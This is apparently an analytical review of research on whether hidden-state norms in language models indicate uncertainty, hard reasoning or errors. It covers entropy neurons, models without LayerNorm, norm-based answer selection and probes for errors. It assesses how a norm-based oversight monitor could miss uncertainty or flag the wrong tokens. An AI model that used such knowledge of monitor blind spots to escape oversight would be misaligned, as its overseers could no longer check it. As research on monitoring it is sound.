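Earlier researchers had noticed entropy neurons, which are final-layer neurons with large output weights and almost no direct effect on the logits. They were puzzling because weight decay penalises large weights, so training should preserve them only if they improve the model's predictions. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) explains how they work.

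Singular value decomposition of the unembedding matrix $W$ sorts the directions of the hidden state by how strongly $W$ amplifies them. GPT-2 Small has 768 such directions, and the amplification drops to almost zero around the 755th. Moving the state along the last dozen directions barely changes any logit, so they form a near-null space. Entropy neurons write almost exclusively into this space.

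Suppose the final state consists of a part $r$ that the unembedding reads and a part $n$ in the near-null space, at right angles to $r$. With the learned gains folded into $W$, the logits under RMSNorm are approximately

$$v \approx \sqrt{d}\;\frac{W r}{\sqrt{\|r\|_2^2+\|n\|_2^2}}.$$

An entropy neuron that lengthens $n$ increases the denominator and leaves the numerator unchanged. Every logit shrinks by the same factor, which keeps the tokens in the same order but narrows the gaps between their logits, so softmax produces a flatter distribution.

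In the four-coordinate model, the third coordinate has zero weight in both tokens' logits, so it belongs to the null space. If a neuron adds 4 to it, the state (4, 0, 2, 0) becomes (4, 0, 6, 0). The norm rises from 4.47 to 7.21, the first token's logit falls from 1.79 to 1.11, and its probability falls from 0.86 to 0.75. The state (6, 0, 4, 0) also has a norm of 7.21, but it gives the first token a probability of 0.84.

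### Testing the neurons by ablation

Stolfo and colleagues tested this mechanism by fixing one neuron's activation at its average value and measuring how much the loss changed. They then repeated the test while holding LayerNorm's divisor at its original value, so the neuron could affect the output only by changing the logits directly. The difference between the two results is the part of the effect that passes through normalisation.

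One experiment in GPT-2 Small compared six entropy neurons with 100 random neurons on 25,600 tokens of web text. Holding the divisor constant did not significantly change the random neurons' effect, but it removed a substantial part of the entropy neurons' effect, and in some cases most of it.

The mechanism is weaker in some model families. Normalisation accounted for about 80 percent of the entropy neurons' effect in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA 2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30 to 40 percent in the Pythia models and Gemma 2B. Training choices may explain part of this variation. Stolfo and colleagues compared two versions of Pythia 160M and found a more pronounced near-null space in the one trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. A norm threshold that roughly tracked these neurons in one model could therefore fail in another with the same architecture.

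*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) later compared base models with versions that had received further training, such as instruction tuning. The two shared most of their entropy neurons, with very similar weights, so these neurons cannot explain why the two differ in confidence. Entropy neurons may also affect more than confidence. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) studied prompts that contradict a model's stored knowledge. Disabling the entropy neurons changed whether the model used the prompt or its stored knowledge, and did so more often than disabling random sets of neurons.

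### More hedging on confident predictions

An entropy neuron can be most active when the model is least uncertain, as happens with repeated text. Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small passages of 100 tokens, each immediately repeated. On the second copy, the model could predict the next token from what had followed the same text in the first. Its loss and entropy fell sharply, and one entropy neuron became much more active. When the researchers capped that neuron's activation at its average from the first copy, the entropy fell by up to another 70 percent.

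The neuron was therefore reducing the model's confidence while the model was still very confident. Stolfo and colleagues interpret this as hedging. On ordinary web text, the neuron slightly increased the loss when the model was right but prevented large losses when the model was confidently wrong. In one passage, the model wrongly gave a high probability to "otherapy" after "Mes", and the neuron reduced the resulting loss.

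The researchers also found that the neuron's activation depends partly on induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. Forcing the most important of these heads to attend only to the first token reduced the neuron's average activation from about 9 to about 4. Capping the neuron had a smaller effect in naturally repeated phrases of six tokens, where it reduced the entropy by up to 20 percent.

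Activating the neuron raises entropy, but the neuron is most active on repeated text, where entropy is low. If its contribution dominated the norm, the norm would rise as the model became more certain. A positive correlation between norm and entropy, such as the one Zhang and colleagues report, may therefore be unreliable for monitoring some kinds of text.

### Uncertainty that bypasses the norm

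Token frequency neurons change a language model's confidence without relying on the final-layer norm. When next-token uncertainty is high, the model's predictions move closer to the token frequencies in its training text. Stolfo and colleagues found that these neurons control this shift by raising or lowering each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency.

They studied these neurons mainly in Pythia 410M, whose training text is public, so they could count token frequencies. In a test like the one for entropy neurons, they fixed a neuron's activation at its average, first letting all the logits change and then holding constant the component that follows token frequency. For five selected neurons, holding this component constant substantially reduced the effect on the loss. They also found similar neurons in GPT-2 Small and Pythia 1B.

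One of these neurons made the model less confident by suppressing common tokens and promoting rare ones. Common tokens are a natural guess when a model is unsure, but Pythia 410M predicted them more often than their frequency justified, so lowering their probabilities moved its predictions closer to the true frequencies.

These neurons write to directions that the unembedding maps to logits, and they affect confidence by changing the logits relative to each other. The norm might rise, fall or stay the same, so a monitor based on it could miss this kind of uncertainty, while predictive entropy would register it.

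### Models without LayerNorm

If entropy neurons depend on normalisation, they should stop working in a model without it. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) made such models by removing LayerNorm from four sizes of GPT-2. They replaced its variable divisor with a fixed average, one normalisation step at a time, and trained the model a little further after each replacement. On a filtered collection of text, the final models' loss was only 0.03 to 0.10 higher than that of the best comparison model. A later version of the paper, *Small Transformers Don’t Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, limits the conclusion to GPT-2-class models.

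Baroni and colleagues then disabled the three strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 Medium. This raised the loss in the original model but had no effect in the version without LayerNorm, even though the neurons there still had the large weights that identify them. Ordinary further training weakened the neurons' effect but did not eliminate it. These results are strong evidence that the neurons work through normalisation in GPT-2.

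The models without LayerNorm were also overconfident. In GPT-2 Medium, average entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and the average gap between confidence and accuracy grew from about 0.02 to 0.03. Baroni and colleagues think the loss of the entropy neurons explains only part of this. Without LayerNorm, other parts of the network receive inputs of varying size, which may also affect how closely the model's confidence matches its accuracy.

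The largest model, GPT-2 XL, failed on a few unusual texts. Its average loss on the unfiltered collection was 130, compared with 2.4 for the original, although its median loss was nearly unchanged. The failures occurred on sequences containing tokens, such as control characters, that were missing from the text used for the further training. The filter removes these sequences. With a fixed divisor, an unusually long final state produces very large logits, which could explain the model's extreme confidence. Baroni and colleagues did not test this explanation. If it is right, normalisation protects language models from the runaway confidence that Hein and colleagues proved for ReLU classifiers, but it also removes a direct link between the final state's length and confidence.

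### The near-null space still affects predictions

*The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (Xu, 2026) shows that directions that select tokens are less cleanly separated from directions that only adjust confidence than the account of entropy neurons implies. Xu studied ten models from the Pythia, Llama and Qwen families and focused on the 5 percent of directions that the unembedding amplifies least.

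For each text, Xu replaced the final state's component in these directions with its average over other texts, and compared the effect with that of random changes of the same length. Xu kept the normalisation divisor fixed, so the entropy-neuron mechanism could not contribute. The replacement moved the logits less than the random changes did, but on average it changed the predicted probabilities several times as much. It changed the most likely token in 25 to 48 percent of texts, depending on the model, compared with 10 to 29 percent for random changes.

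Most logits belong to tokens with almost no chance of appearing. After "She poured the milk into the", the prediction depends mainly on the small difference between the logits of "cup" and "glass". Xu found that the leading candidates often differ along the weakly amplified directions. A change along these directions can reverse the choice between two plausible words while barely affecting the logits overall.

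Xu's result is compatible with the ablations because the two interventions differed. Stolfo and colleagues changed the output of individual neurons, while Xu replaced everything the state held in the weakest directions. Xu also used a wider band, 5 percent of the directions compared with about 1 percent for LLaMA 2 7B in the earlier work. Still, Xu's result means that a monitor can't treat all length in these directions as uncertainty, because some of it helps choose the next word.

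### Equal changes in length and direction

Although the overall length of the final state has no effect, the length of a state in the middle of the network can affect how later layers change it. In *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, Vardhan and Teja (2026) compared changes in length and direction in layers 8 to 15 of the 24-layer Pythia-410M.

They made both kinds of change move the vector by the same distance $\delta$. To change only the length, they multiplied the vector by $1 \pm \delta/\|h\|_2$. To change only the direction, they rotated it towards a random direction by the angle

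$$\theta = \arccos\left(1-\frac{\delta^2}{2\|h\|_2^2}\right).$$

For a vector of length 20 and a distance of 5, the first method gives a length of 15 or 25, and the second rotates the vector by about 14 degrees.

Without any change, the model had a loss of 4.11 on 281 sentences from Wikipedia and an accuracy of 89.5 percent on 200 pairs of sentences that tested agreement between subject and verb. For example, it had to assign a higher probability to "The dogs run" than to "The dogs runs".

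| Distance moved | Added loss, length changed | Added loss, direction changed | Grammar accuracy, length changed | Grammar accuracy, direction changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.70 | 3.76 | 69.1% | 87.9% |
| 10 | 3.26 | 7.06 | 56.0% | 77.1% |
| 15 | 4.60 | 7.72 | 53.5% | 67.4% |

Changing the vectors' direction raised the loss more than changing their length did, but changing length did more damage to grammar. Vardhan and Teja suggest that length carries information about a word's place in the sentence's grammatical structure. Tokens deeper in the structure had slightly longer vectors, and changing the lengths mostly removed this pattern. But the original correlation was only 0.14, so depth accounted for about 2 percent of the variation in length. That seems too little to explain a 20-point drop in accuracy.

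The comparison also became unequal in later layers, because the changes in direction grew more than the changes in length. From an initial distance of 5, the changes in direction grew to about 124 by the final layer and the changes in length to about 39. This could explain part of the difference in loss. The grammar result is harder to explain this way, because the smaller final displacement did more damage.

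The two tests also measure very different abilities. At a distance of 10, the directional change raised the loss to about 11.2, which is worse than the loss of about 10.8 from guessing uniformly among Pythia's roughly 50,000 tokens. Yet the model still chose the grammatical sentence 77 percent of the time.

The results do not generalise well across architectures. The larger Pythia-1.4B and OPT-1.3B, which also use LayerNorm, showed the same pattern for loss. The pattern reversed in TinyLlama-1.1B, which uses RMSNorm, where small changes in length did about five times as much damage as changes in direction. Vardhan and Teja suspect that the type of normalisation explains the reversal, but the models differ in other ways. For example, the Llama model that Kumar and colleagues measured had much shorter hidden states than Pythia, and a change of fixed size is proportionally larger for a shorter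 vector. Guda also found that halving the length of most of the state hardly changed the predictions of ten newer models, which is evidence against a simple rule that RMSNorm makes models sensitive to length.

The grammar result suggests that an oversight system would be wrong to treat every change in a middle-layer norm as a sign of uncertainty, because the norm may also help the model process sentence structure.

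### Splitting the norm into useful parts

The final norm can rise for several reasons. If the whole vector grows, the probabilities stay the same. If only the part that the unembedding uses grows, the logits grow and the model usually becomes more certain. If only the near-null part grows, the model becomes less certain. The norm alone doesn't distinguish these cases.

An operator with access to the hidden states could measure the two parts separately. This requires decomposing the unembedding matrix once and then projecting each final state onto the near-null directions. The fraction

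$$\frac{\|n\|_2^2}{\|r\|_2^2+\|n\|_2^2}$$

is the share of the squared length that the unembedding barely reads. It is 0.2 for (4, 0, 2, 0) and 0.69 for (4, 0, 6, 0), and it stays the same when the whole state doubles. This makes it a better measure of how strongly normalisation shrinks the logits than the norm itself.

Researchers would still need to check the fraction in each model. Xu's results show that the near-null part can affect which token ranks first. The boundary between the two parts is also partly arbitrary, because amplification in Xu's models declined smoothly into the weakest 5 percent of directions, without the sharp drop seen in GPT-2 Small.

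A more direct method would run the ablation test on each token. The operator would identify the model's entropy neurons in advance, compute the next-token probabilities normally, and then compute them again with those neurons fixed at their average activation. The difference in entropy between the two distributions would estimate how much the neurons changed the model's confidence at that token. Only the final normalisation and the unembedding would need to run twice.

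This could distinguish two predictions with the same entropy. In one, the leading tokens have nearly equal logits before the entropy neurons act. In the other, one token has a clear lead, but the neurons shrink it. The output probabilities can look alike, but the second calculation would show a large change only in the latter case. Stolfo and colleagues found that shrinking the lead limits the loss on confidently wrong predictions, but they did not test whether the amount of shrinkage can predict which answers are wrong.

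## Whether a high norm marks hard reasoning

A high hidden-state norm could also mean that the model is working hard on its answer. Zhang and colleagues argue this and call the norm a signal of "reasoning intensity". If they are right, a monitor could use the norm to find the difficult steps in a long answer, and a reviewer could check those first. Zhang and colleagues support the claim with a theorem, correlations, an experiment that shrank high-norm vectors, and three methods that raise test scores.

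### Choosing the reasoning features

Their starting point is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that approximates a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

$$h \approx \sum_i z_i\,d_i.$$

Each direction $d_i$ is called a feature, and $z_i \ge 0$ is its activation. Training penalises the total activation, so most activations are zero for any given token. Researchers hope that each feature then corresponds to something recognisable, such as computer code or arithmetic.

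Zhang and colleagues trained a separate autoencoder for each layer, using hidden states from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The model answered each question twice, once reasoning step by step and once trying to answer directly. The researchers averaged each feature's activation over the tokens of each response and selected the features whose averages differed most. In the Qwen3 models, these "reasoning features" were weak in the early and middle layers and rose sharply in the last quarter. In two Llama models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, they rose only in the last few layers.

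Comparing two responses to the same question controls for subject but not wording. At layer 30 of Qwen3-8B, the reasoning features were most active on words such as "but", "so", "thus" and "if". Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the features capture reasoning, but the features could also be responding to words that are common in step-by-step answers.

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested this possibility on features chosen by a similar contrast, between reasoning traces and ordinary web text. They inserted a few of each feature's most activating tokens into text that contained no reasoning. Depending on the model, layer and dataset, 45 to 90 percent of the features became significantly more active. For 248 of the remaining features, they used another language model to write texts that contained no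 reasoning but activated the feature, and paraphrases of reasoning that did not activate it. None of the 248 met the criteria for a genuine reasoning feature.

Web text differs from reasoning traces in subject as well as style, so this contrast was cruder than the one Zhang and colleagues used. Ma and colleagues also acknowledge that reasoning may be spread over many features. Even so, their result means a strong link between the norm and such features would not be enough to show that the norm is linked to reasoning.

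### The theorem

The theorem connects the reasoning features to the norm. It compares the average hidden state over a thinking response, $\bar h_{\text{think}}$, with the average over a direct answer, $\bar h_{\text{non}}$, under four assumptions:

1. The autoencoder's directions have length 1 and are nearly at right angles to one another.
2. The autoencoder reconstructs hidden states with little error.
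3. The two averages share a base component. The thinking average adds a reasoning component nearly at right angles to it, and the other average adds only a little noise.
4. One set of features represents the base component, and an almost entirely separate set $R$ represents the reasoning component.

The full proof also assumes that the base features are about equally active in both responses. If $\Delta z_i$ is the difference in a feature's average activation, then

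$$\sum_{i\in R}\Delta z_i = \Theta\!\left(\sqrt{\|\bar h_{\text{think}}\|_2^2-\|\bar h_{\text{non}}\|_2^2}\right),$$

where Θ means that the two sides are equal up to constant factors.

The core of the proof is Pythagoras' theorem. When Zhang and colleagues checked the assumptions, the base component had a length of about 186 and the reasoning component about 117. The cosine between them was 0.057, so they were nearly at right angles. If they were exactly at right angles, their sum would have a length of 220, which is 18 percent longer than the base component alone. The other assumptions also held approximately. For example, the average reconstruction error was 8.7 percent.

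The added component is whatever distinguishes the two averages, whether or not that is reasoning. A component for an informal style would lengthen the vector in the same way.

The theorem also concerns the norm of an averaged state, while a monitor would measure the norms of individual tokens' states. The theorem's limits are loose as well. In the theorem, the upper limit grows with the square root of the number of reasoning features active at one token. But an average over a response includes every feature active anywhere in it, and the last step of the proof uses the total number of reasoning features. Zhang and colleagues identified 668, whose square root is about 26. With limits that far apart, the response with the larger increase in norm could have the smaller increase in reasoning-feature activation.

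### Correlations across layers

In four models, the norm had rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.88 with the activation of the reasoning features. Three alternative measures, including the entropy of the attention weights, had negative or near-zero correlations with that activation.

These correlations are calculated across layers, and both quantities rise with depth. Any two quantities that rise with depth will correlate, even if they are unrelated within each layer. Suppose the norm and the feature activation each had a correlation of 0.92 with the layer number. Depth alone would then produce a correlation of 0.92 × 0.92, or 0.85, between them, and the partial correlation controlling for depth would be about zero. Zhang and colleagues report neither a control for depth nor correlations within single layers, so the figures of 0.84 to 0.88 are weak evidence.

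The correlations of 0.52 to 0.67 with the final output's entropy are harder to dismiss this way, because a token has the same final entropy whichever layer the norm comes from. However, high entropy does not always indicate reasoning. *Unified Data Selection for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes high-entropy tokens as forks between competing ways to continue. But entropy is also high when several phrasings would do equally well, and entropy neurons can increase the final state's norm without any reasoning.

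Comparing norms at a fixed layer avoids the problem of depth. At layer 34 of Qwen3-8B, the norm was consistently higher in thinking responses than in direct answers. But the two kinds of response also used different words, and many of the connectives that activated the reasoning features also had the longest vectors in late layers. Zhang and colleagues argue that the model does not just give long vectors to a fixed list of words, citing five sample answers in which words specific to the problem, such as "array", also had long vectors. They did not test this directly by comparing each token's norm with that token's usual norm.

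In *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) measure effort differently and find a different pattern for connectives. They convert the hidden state at every layer into a next-token prediction and count a token as "deep-thinking" if this prediction approaches the final one only in about the last 15 percent of layers. In their example, the predictions of words such as "and" and "is" often settled early, while those of calculation results settled late. The two findings can both be true, since a long vector at "if" may reflect the difficulty of choosing what comes after it. But the two measures place effort at different points in an answer.

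### Shrinking long vectors

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether accuracy depends on the hidden states with the highest norms. In the last quarter of layers, they multiplied these states by 0.1. As a control, they did the same to an equal share of randomly chosen tokens. The table gives accuracy in percent when they shrank the hidden states of 1 percent of tokens per layer. GSM8K consists of grade-school math word problems and GPQA of graduate-level science questions. Llama 8B is the smaller of the two models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

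| Model and test | Unchanged | Random tokens shrunk | High-norm tokens shrunk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 95.4 | 83.3 | 70.4 |
| Qwen3-14B, GSM8K | 96.1 | 90.3 | 86.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, GPQA | 58.8 | 46.8 | 11.4 |
| Qwen3-14B, MMLU-Pro | 73.6 | 60.2 | 50.9 |
| Llama 8B, GSM8K | 88.3 | 86.1 | 84.9 |
| Llama 8B, GPQA | 50.5 | 48.6 | 47.6 |

Shrinking long vectors did more damage than the control in every row, although the difference was small in the Llama model. The control matched the number of tokens but not the length removed. A 90% reduction removes 270 from a vector of length 300 but 90 from one of length 100.

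This mismatch does not necessarily explain the result. Normalisation cancels the change in the next component's input, but later updates rotate a shortened vector more than they would have rotated the original. An update of length 30 at right angles rotates a vector shortened from 300 to 30 by 45 degrees, and one shortened from 100 to 10 by 72 degrees. If updates were the same size everywhere, the experiment would therefore have disturbed the originally short vectors more, which would make the greater damage from shortening long ones more striking.

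But updates vary in size. Some tokens, including full stops and newlines, can carry massive activations that a layer near the end cancels. If the experiment reduces an entry of 3,000 to 300 and the later layer still adds −3,000, the result is −2,700 instead of 0. An error that large could ruin the next prediction, whether or not the token had anything to do with reasoning. Zhang and colleagues do not report excluding such tokens.

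In one example, a model had to work out a sum of money that three friends shared. Shrinking the hidden states of 271 randomly chosen tokens out of 2,048 put stray words from other languages in its answer, but the model still reached the correct total of $120. Shrinking the states of 91 high-norm tokens reduced the text to fragments and repeated symbols. This shows that the high-norm states mattered for producing coherent text. To show that they matter specifically for reasoning, the researchers would have to run the same test on tasks that need little reasoning and compare the damage. They would also have to match the random and high-norm tokens by word and by how much the shrinking changed their states.

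### Peaks within a response

To find unusually long vectors while a model is writing, Zhang and colleagues use a standard rule for outliers. If $Q_1$ and $Q_3$ are the 25th and 75th percentiles of the norms at a layer, a token counts as a peak when

$$\|h\|_2 \ge Q_3 + 1.5\,(Q_3-Q_1).$$

With quartiles of 90 and 110, the threshold is 140. The software updates the quartiles as new tokens arrive, so it needs no calibration data.

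Zhang and colleagues also tried a fixed threshold, set to the mean norm on MMLU-Pro. With a peak-triggered method, Qwen3-4B scored 70.0 percent on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, using the moving threshold and 23.3 percent using the fixed one. On GPQA, accuracy fell from 51.6 to 25.8 percent, but on GSM8K it hardly changed. A possible explanation is that norms are generally higher on the hard tests, so the fixed threshold triggered far too many interventions there. The researchers conclude that no single cutoff works across benchmarks.

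The moving threshold solves this problem for its original purpose, but it limits the rule's use for oversight. The threshold is set from the quartiles of each response's norms, so if every norm doubled, the threshold would double too and the rule would mark exactly the same tokens. The rule can therefore locate unusual steps within an answer but can't identify an answer that is unusual as a whole. Long answers would also contain some peaks by chance. If the norms were normally distributed, about 0.35 percent would exceed the threshold, or about seven tokens in a 2,000-token answer.

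### Three ways to use the norm

Zhang and colleagues describe three methods that use the norm to change a model's reasoning or choose between its answers. Recursion runs a layer again on its own output when the norm peaks. Steering stores high-norm states from earlier in the same answer, finds the one most similar to the current state, and adds it to that state. The paper is inconsistent about what triggers steering, which is a peak in the main text but a run of low norms in the pseudocode. Selection generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest norm-based score.

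The table gives Qwen3-4B's accuracy in percent. NQ-Open contains factual questions, and PubMedQA contains questions about medical research abstracts.

| Test | Unchanged | Recursion | Steering | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 60.0 | 70.0 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| GSM8K | 95.4 | 95.5 | 96.7 | 96.2 |
| MMLU-Pro | 67.9 | 71.7 | 71.2 | 71.4 |
| NQ-Open | 28.8 | 25.2 | 25.2 | 26.8 |
| PubMedQA | 68.2 | 66.8 | 67.0 | 67.8 |

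The reported gain was 4.5 percent on average across the reasoning benchmarks and 9.1 percent on hard tests such as AIME. These are relative gains, so a rise in score from 60.0 to 66.7 counts as 11 percent. On AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems, that rise means two more problems solved. The researchers averaged eight runs to reduce noise and also found gains in the Phi-4 and Gemma 3 models.

When output entropy or token probability guided the steering instead of the norm, Qwen3-4B solved 56.7 percent of the AIME 2024 problems, fewer than without steering. Steering guided by the autoencoder's features gave 65.0 percent, almost as much as the norm. For recursion, Zhang and colleagues report no comparison with rerunning a layer at random tokens, so some of its benefit could come from the extra computation. But more computation did not always help, as accuracy on AIME 2024 fell to 36.7 percent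 with up to eight repetitions.

### Does selection reward long answers?

Selection is the method closest to what a monitor would do, because it scores finished answers without changing them. In the main text, the score is the sum of the norms over all tokens and the middle and late layers. This sum favours long answers. For example, a 4,000-token answer with an average norm of 100 scores 400,000 per layer, while a 2,000-token answer with an average norm of 150 scores 300,000.

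Yet a preference for long answers should make selection worse. In *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025), choosing the answer with the shortest reasoning from several answers to the same question raised average accuracy on mathematics tests by 2.2 to 15.7 percentage points over a random choice. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found that correct reasoning was shorter on average than incorrect reasoning in Qwen3, the family that Zhang and colleagues studied most. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found more errors in longer answers on six mathematics datasets, even among answers that had not reached the length limit.

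The gains from selection are therefore unlikely to come from length alone. An ablation by Zhang and colleagues supports this. Dividing the number of peaks by the number of tokens worked about as well as the plain sum, with 60.0 percent on AIME 2025 against 62.5 percent for the sum, and 66.7 percent for both on AIME 2024. But Zhang and colleagues are inconsistent about which score produced their main results. In one appendix they describe a sum of peak heights over the last third of the answer, and in another they name the length-corrected count as the default. They also don't compare selection with choosing the longest or shortest answer.

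Furuya and Tanimura (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, score answers by how far the hidden state moves from one token to the next, $\|h_t-h_{t-1}\|_2$, giving more weight to the layers that change the state most. This distance depends partly on the norm, since doubling both vectors doubles it. In reasoning models, correct answers scored higher than incorrect ones. The difference was largest in mathematics and science and much smaller in subjects such as history and law.

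The number of tokens was also a competitive predictor in their tests. But when they grouped Qwen3-4B's answers to a set of mathematics problems by length, their score still separated correct from incorrect answers within the groups. This makes it more plausible that the size of hidden states, or of changes in them, holds some information about successful reasoning. It doesn't show that the norm alone would separate correct from incorrect answers of similar length.

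The selection result also appears to conflict with the norm's correlation with entropy. *EAGer* (2025) reports a correlation of about −0.55 between the highest token entropy in an answer and the model's success rate. If a higher norm means higher entropy, choosing the answer with the highest norm should favour failures. Both results can hold if entropy mainly separates hard questions from easy ones, since selection compares answers to the same question. All eight answers to a hard problem may have high norms, and the correct one may have the highest. A monitor, however, would have to compare answers to different questions.

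### Norms on different tests

In Qwen3-8B, the total norm per response was two to three times as high on AIME and GPQA as on grade-school problems. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that harder tasks lead to longer answers, which add more terms to the total. An operator could identify long answers by counting tokens, without measuring norms.

The other statistics depend less directly on length. The ratio of the last layer's norm to the first layer's was highest on AIME and GPQA and low on the grade-school problems, so it may indicate difficulty. Peaks were rare but large on mathematics tests, and more frequent but smaller on knowledge tests. GPQA had high totals like AIME, but its peaks resembled those on knowledge tests. A monitor that counted peaks would therefore flag more steps in knowledge questions even when the mathematics questions were harder.

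The six benchmarks in these comparisons differ in format and vocabulary as well as difficulty. A better test would compare easy and hard problems of the same type, with answers of similar length.

### Why the sign differs from vision

In image classifiers, longer vectors often indicate familiar inputs. In this study, they accompany difficult steps and uncertain predictions. Zhang and colleagues try to explain both patterns by the pressure that training puts on hidden states. Let $p_j$ be the predicted probability of token $j$, $e_j$ its output vector and $k$ the correct token. The gradient of the loss is then

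$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h} = \sum_j \left(p_j-\mathbf{1}[j=k]\right)e_j,$$

where $\mathbf{1}[j=k]$ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others. The gradient is large when the model gives the correct token a low probability. Rare words, ambiguous passages and the turning points of an argument would therefore receive the strongest corrections. Over many training steps, Zhang and colleagues argue, these corrections lengthen the hidden states at such tokens, so that the norm records how much training effort they took.

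The formula omits the final normalisation, and it is this normalisation that removes any direct reward for a longer final state. Repeated corrections could still lengthen the state indirectly, as they seem to have done in Haas and colleagues' image classifiers. In those classifiers, however, familiar images produced the longest vectors.

Zhang and colleagues say that high norms may occur both on tokens that are easy for the model and on tokens that were once hard to learn. Because this explanation allows both, an operator can't use it to decide whether to flag high norms or low ones.

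The two patterns may not conflict, because they come from different comparisons. The image studies compare inputs from different sources. Zhang and colleagues compare steps and tasks that differ in difficulty and do not test whether the inputs are unfamiliar. A competition problem can be hard even for a model that has seen thousands of similar ones. If unfamiliar text shortened the vectors by 10 percent and hard reasoning lengthened them by about as much, a difficult question in an unfamiliar field would have an ordinary norm, and a monitor based on the norm alone would not flag it.

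### Deliberation and correctness

In their closing impact statement, Zhang and colleagues say that the norm measures the intensity of deliberation, not factual correctness, but in an appendix they call the pattern of norm peaks a reliable proxy for correct solutions. The results on factual questions contradict this second claim. On NQ-Open, the answers with the highest norm scores were right 26.8 percent of the time in Qwen3-4B, compared with 28.8 percent for the baseline. In Llama 8B, the figures were 22.1 and 23.2 percent.

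Zhang and colleagues suggest that models overthink questions that call only for recall. That could explain why recursion and steering hurt on these questions, since both change how the model works. Selection doesn't change the answers, so its losses suggest that a higher norm is a slightly bad sign on recall questions, while it is a good sign on mathematics problems. An operator would need to know which kind of question a user had asked to interpret a high norm.

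## Whether the norm predicts errors that output probabilities miss

The fourth premise is that the norm can help detect errors that output probabilities miss. Otherwise, a norm-based monitor would only duplicate one based on output confidence. A direct test would be to predict errors from the output alone, then add the norm and see whether the predictions improve. The main studies don't do this. They test hidden states as a whole and use the norm only as a control variable or as one part of a larger score.

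### Surprise at the next token

Carmichael comes closest to a direct test. It measures error as a language model's cross-entropy loss on each token of Wikipedia text, which is high when the model gave the actual next token a low probability. Output confidence predicts the loss fairly well because confident predictions are usually right, but it fails when a confident prediction is wrong. For example, if the top token has a probability of 0.95 and a different token follows, the loss is at least about 3.0.

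To isolate such cases, Carmichael fits a linear regression that predicts the loss from output confidence and the norm of the hidden state. A token is labeled positive if its loss exceeds the prediction, for example 2.0 when the prediction was 1.2. Carmichael then trains a linear probe to predict this label from the hidden state at one layer. The final score is the partial rank correlation between the probe's output and the loss, controlling for confidence and the norm.

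This is a narrow kind of error. The model did not write the text, and a token can have a high loss even when no one made a mistake, such as when a writer picks one of several good synonyms. Carmichael does not claim that the measure captures truth or correct reasoning.

### How much of the signal is output confidence

In the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, the controls reduced the probe's correlation with the loss from 0.514 to 0.289. Across 14 models from six families, the controls removed 60.3 percent of the correlation on average, so in a typical model more than half of what the probe found was already visible in the output. The reduction ranged from 43.8 percent (GPT-2) to 75.8 percent (Llama 3.1 8B).

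For three models, Carmichael also reports how the probe's correlation changes with each set of controls.

| Controls | GPT-2 124M | Qwen 2.5 7B | Pythia 410M |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.514 | 0.650 | 0.175 |
| Norm | 0.514 | 0.646 | 0.212 |
| Output confidence | 0.289 | 0.236 | 0.092 |
| Output confidence and norm | 0.289 | 0.240 | 0.107 |
| Output confidence, norm and predictive entropy | 0.211 | 0.103 | 0.035 |

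The last row matters for anyone building a monitor, since entropy is as easy to compute as confidence. In Qwen, the three controls together removed 84 percent of the original correlation. The 60.3 percent figure does not control for entropy, so it understates how much of the signal the output already contains.

Some of the signal survived stricter checks. In GPT-2, a correlation of 0.319 remained after controlling for a small network that predicted the loss from confidence and the norm, and so could correct for miscalibrated confidence. Carmichael also trained a network to predict the loss from the final layer's hidden state and added its predictions as a further control. This left a correlation of 0.140 at GPT-2's layer 8, about half of the signal there. The middle of the network therefore held some information about upcoming errors that this readout of the final state did not recover.

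### The near-zero score for the norm

Carmichael also scored four simple statistics of GPT-2's hidden states, using the same controls, and reports that all of them lose their signal.

| Statistic at layer 11 | Partial correlation with the loss |
|---|---|
| Activation norm | −0.002 |
| "Goodness", the sum of squared entries | −0.010 |
| Share of active entries | −0.057 |
| Activation entropy | −0.110 |
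| Trained linear probe | 0.282 |

The norm is one of the controls, so the first row doesn't show that the norm is useless. The calculation subtracts from each variable whatever the controls predict, and the norm predicts itself perfectly, so only rounding error remains. Goodness is the square of the norm, so it puts the tokens in the same order, and the test uses only their order. Both scores had to be near zero, even if the norm predicted the loss very well. Only the results for the share of active entries and activation entropy are real findings.

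Controlling for the norm as well as output confidence left the probe's correlation at 0.289 in GPT-2 and moved it from 0.236 to 0.240 in Qwen, so the probe's signal did not come only from the norm. In GPT-2, the probe's direction was also almost at right angles to the direction in which hidden states vary most, and the ten most variable directions accounted for only 3.7 percent of it. A signal confined to directions with so little variation is unlikely to affect the norm much.

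Still, an unchanged correlation doesn't show that the norm has nothing to add. The regression had already removed the norm's linear contribution from the probe's training labels, so the probe had little reason to learn it. The arithmetic also leaves room for a useful norm. Let $a$ be the correlation between the probe and the norm, and $b$ the correlation between the norm and the loss, both after controlling for confidence. Adding the norm as a control changes the probe's correlation from 0.289 to

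$$\frac{0.289 - ab}{\sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}}.$$

The result is 0.289 if $a$ and $b$ are both zero, but it is also 0.289 if $a$ is 0.05 and $b$ is 0.33. In the second case, the norm would predict the loss better than the probe does.

### The missing number

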